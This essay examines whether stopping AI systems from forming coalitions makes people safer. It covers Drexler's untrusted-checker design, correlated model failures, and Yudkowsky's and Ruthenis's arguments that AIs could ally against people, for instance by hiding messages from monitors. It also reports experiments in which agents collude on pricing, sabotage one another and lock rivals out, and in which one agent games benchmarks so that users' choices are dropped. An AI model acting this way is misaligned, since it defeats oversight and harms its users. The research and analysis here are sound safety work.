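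## Are people safer if AI systems cannot form stable coalitions?

People are safer if AI systems that check one another can't agree to hide each other's faults. But preventing coalitions doesn't stop systems from all making the same mistake without agreeing to, and it can do harm where agents share work and need to settle disputes. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could stop systems much more capable than people from cooperating.

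### Using untrusted systems to check one another

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that people could safely use AI systems far more capable than themselves without trusting any of them. The essay adapts part of an earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. In Drexler's design, some systems propose plans and others look for faults in those plans. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out, and other systems monitor the work.

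Drexler lists conditions that make it easier or harder for the fault-finders to collude with the systems they check, and argues that designers have practical reasons to choose the harder conditions anyway:

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Practical reason to choose the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals improve the answers |
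| A plot that works without everyone | A plot that one defector can ruin | Any one of several critics can flag a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't see | Fixed models that start each task afresh give steadier results |
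| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Each system needs training only for its own task |

Much of this fits cartel theory, in which betrayal is more tempting when there are more members, their actions are hidden and they meet only once. Starting each task afresh would also remove the memories that sustained collusion in Cahyono's experiment. A coalition may still form under these conditions, but its members would gain by leaving it.

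Adding more critics helps only if one objection is enough to stop a bad answer. If each critic independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a deception, five critics would all stay silent 59 per cent of the time, and fifty only 0.5 per cent of the time. But if a majority could approve the answer, a coalition could still get a deceptive answer through after several members defected. Giving every critic a veto would also block sound answers. If each critic independently objected to 10 per cent of sound answers, fifty critics would block almost all of them, so people would need a way to tell good objections from bad ones.

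### Competing systems with partly human goals

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) make a similar recommendation in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, but from a more pessimistic premise. They argue that nobody can make an AI system always act as people intend. In their view, a system with general intelligence must be able to run any computation, and results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing imply that no procedure can predict everything such a system will do. A second system built to control the first would have the same limit. They therefore recommend that people maintain a variety of competing systems and side with whichever are closest to human interests.

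The mathematics rules out a test that works for every possible program, but people can still prove that particular programs behave as intended. It therefore doesn't show that perfect alignment is impossible. The recommendation to use competing systems might still be sound, since they could be useful even if perfect alignment were only very difficult.

To test the idea, the researchers had language models debate questions such as how to stop the exploitation of nature, even if that required radical changes to civilisation. Commercial models, including ChatGPT-4 and Grok, debated alongside a person who tried to provoke them. Open models debated alongside two models instructed to be subversive. The researchers measured how the tone and meaning of comments shifted, and how often agents said they agreed. The commercial models' comments formed at most five clusters of opinion, while the open models'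 comments formed more than twelve.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard this variety as a source of resilience. They mention alliances and the distribution of resources in their design, but they measured neither. The agents controlled nothing and had nothing to gain by joining forces, so the debates can't show whether competing systems would restrain one another. Two of the open models also agreed strongly with the subversive ones, which suggests that a varied population may include agents that go along with a harmful one.

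The paper also supports competition by claiming that, if the systems are independent and have unrelated goals, the chance that all of them turn harmful at the same time falls exponentially as their number grows.

### Failing together without an alliance

If five systems each fail in 10 per cent of cases and their failures are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases. If half of each system's failures instead have a shared cause, such as a false claim in the data from which all five learned, then all five fail together in about 5 per cent of cases, 5,000 times as often. Adding a sixth system would make a joint failure ten times rarer if the failures were independent, but would barely change the rate if they had a shared cause. Rules against collusion wouldn't prevent these joint failures, because they happen without collusion.

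Language models share many failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. With so few joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these shared failures.

Comparing models two at a time can miss the risk that they all fail together. Suppose A and B each fail half the time, independently. If C fails whenever A and B both fail or both succeed, every pair is still independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. If C instead fails only when exactly one of A and B fails, every pair is again independent, but the three never fail together. Chen found that the correlations between pairs of models predicted a joint failure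 rate of about 2.3 per cent, less than half the actual rate.

One might hope to avoid shared failures by buying models from different companies. In Chen's tests of 15 models on a mix of subjects, the errors of two models from one family had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. For models from different families the figure was 0.46. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what such a difference is worth. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

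p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The study tested 15 open models on true and false statements, mostly by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, that would reduce the share of statements both get wrong from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. If their errors were fully independent, the share would be 1 per cent. Replacing one of the two models with one that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time would reduce the share more, to 2.9 per cent, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

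In the actual tests, two models from the same family both accepted a false statement 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for two models from different families. With another kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A checker's accuracy therefore probably matters more than who made it. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family from the agents they watch. That may still be a wise precaution against collusion between copies of a model, which Gorbett and colleagues did not test.

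Models that fail together often give the same wrong answer, so a vote may not reveal the error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

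These results are less damaging to Drexler's design than to voting. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, so a dissenter was nearly always available, but recognising it is difficult. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing which model to trust on each question, and none clearly beat always using the best model. Dissent is most useful when people can check the objection itself, as when a critic shows them an input that makes a program crash.

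Talking to each other can also make AI systems less independent. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents different roles and opinions and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with less variety of opinion than the same agents working alone, and in 53 runs every agent that still took a side took the same one. Prompts designed to preserve disagreement mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round. All the agents in a run shared one small model, so more varied groups might keep their differences longer.

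Keeping agents apart can make their decisions worse, because one agent may know something the others need. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions where the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. After discussion, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups using other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An overseer could record each agent's judgement before any discussion, which would preserve the early disagreements and still let the agents share what they know.

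### Would rival systems ally against people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected to Drexler that even systems with different goals and different failures might find it worthwhile to cooperate against people. He described twenty systems much smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, but people have arranged matters so that betrayal seems the better choice. Yudkowsky thinks it arrogant to expect the arrangement to hold, because the systems may find a way to cooperate that its designers missed. For example, each system could predict how the others are likely to reason and cooperate if it expects enough of them to do the same.

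AI systems don't need similar goals to gain from cooperating against people. Suppose A and B each want sole control of a resource that people now hold, and each values control at 1 and any other result at 0. If they seize the resource together and toss a coin for it, each expects 0.5, so both gain. Neither gains from the deal only if their goals are directly opposed, so that each counts the other's victory as a loss of 1.

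A designer can set two AI systems against each other on a task by splitting a fixed reward between them, so that a critic gains exactly what the proposer loses. No deal that only redivides the reward can then benefit both. But both could still gain by finding a way to take more from the people who provide the reward, just as two players in a three-player zero-sum game can ally against the third.

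Drexler replied that general claims about smart entities don't address a specific design, and that ruling out a promising approach would take something close to a theorem. He also rejects the assumption of twenty minds with lasting goals, because a system can perform a bounded task, such as designing a machine, at a superhuman level without having any goal beyond it. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could protect people from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler thinks they could, by helping people plan and build defences first. Much of the dispute is about what kind of system people will build, and how long the safer kind could protect them.

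A shared gain doesn't make an alliance stable, as the water cartel showed. The members of Yudkowsky's alliance also need a reason to trust one another. A 2023 essay by Thane Ruthenis on the forum LessWrong, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, suggests several:

- Better reasoners should come to think in increasingly similar ways. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and could expect them to cooperate if it did.
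- Systems that understood their own goals precisely could build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mix of them, and check its code before handing over power.
- They could hide messages in ordinary text or code that people wouldn't notice.

Ruthenis thinks the general argument works even without these methods. Powerful parties exclude weaker ones because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often. Ruthenis imagines a tribe that tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet with each other far more often than with the tribe and understand each other's hints. By the time the tribe returns with its offer, the powers have made a better deal without it.

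One reader objected, pointing out that colonial powers fought each other constantly and that some peoples did much better than others depending on which power they sided with. Ruthenis doubted that playing the powers against each other had often left the colonised better off. The reader also argued that systems partly aligned with human interests would form a coalition with people, and that the rest might then form a rival one. Another reader objected that most software doesn't negotiate. It receives a request with no unnecessary details, answers it and keeps no memory of it. A system used this way would have no information about who was asking or whether anyone was watching, and no time to consider a deal. Drexler recommends something close to this, but many LLM agents already have memories and work on long tasks.

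### Cooperation between systems that think alike

Researchers can already test a simple version of Ruthenis's point about similar reasoning. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated once similarity reached a threshold somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. The models mostly gave self-interested reasons.

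The logic resembles a calculation in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent expects its partner to copy its choice with probability b and otherwise to defect. Cooperating is then worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if b is above one-third. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's. One of the nine models, GPT-5.4 mini, likewise defected no matter how similar its partner was supposed to be.

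This kind of cooperation became much harder with more than two players, as Drexler would predict. If each of nineteen partners independently matched an agent's choice 95 per cent of the time, all nineteen would match it only 38 per cent of the time. Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise, so a designer could perhaps weaken an alliance by telling its members that they are different from one another.

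Limiting communication may not be enough to stop similar systems from coordinating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than 20 models could choose the same answer as an unseen partner. The models often did as well as people, though people did better when the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than models from different families.

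Anthropic's pricing and queueing tests suggested that similarity helps most when every member has to do the same thing. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports the same pattern for two copies of a model across several kinds of game. Colluding reviewers would therefore benefit from being alike, since they only have to approve everything. But similarity can also end cooperation. Although Anthropic's agents could talk to one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their own rewards.

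None of these tests involved an alliance against people or systems smarter than their designers. In the real cases of unauthorised coordination that Anderson reviewed, the public evidence doesn't show any agent trying to report or stop the others.

### When agents can't make peace

Agents that have not formed a coalition may sabotage one another, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's codebase experiment when they had orders to use different programming languages. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model, and in each trial three copies of the model worked for four hours, initially unaware of one another.

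With every model, the agents soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of the system and disguised their own work to protect it. Anyone who relied on the shared program would have suffered too. One agent considered locking out its rivals because it feared that endless fighting would make the program unusable.

Trials could end in a truce, in victory by force, with all but one agent giving up, or without a settlement. Most trials with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first won by force, then restored the others' access. Anthropic doesn't attribute the truces simply to greater ability, since more capable models can also attack faster. The trials were too short to show how long a truce would last.

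In many successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and explained that their instructions conflicted. They then asked a person to decide. Preventing agents from making agreements would have ruled out this outcome, which their users would probably have wanted.

Other truces left the users out. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep the version of the program that performed best. In one trial, the agent writing in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the languages their users had asked for.

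To reach that deal, the agents had to work out what the others wanted, propose a rule they would all accept and keep to it after losing. The same skills would probably help agents collude. Anthropic didn't test this directly, though its agents did collude in the pricing test. A designer who wants agents to make truces but not collude could let them negotiate but require them to disclose any deal and leave the final decision to their users.
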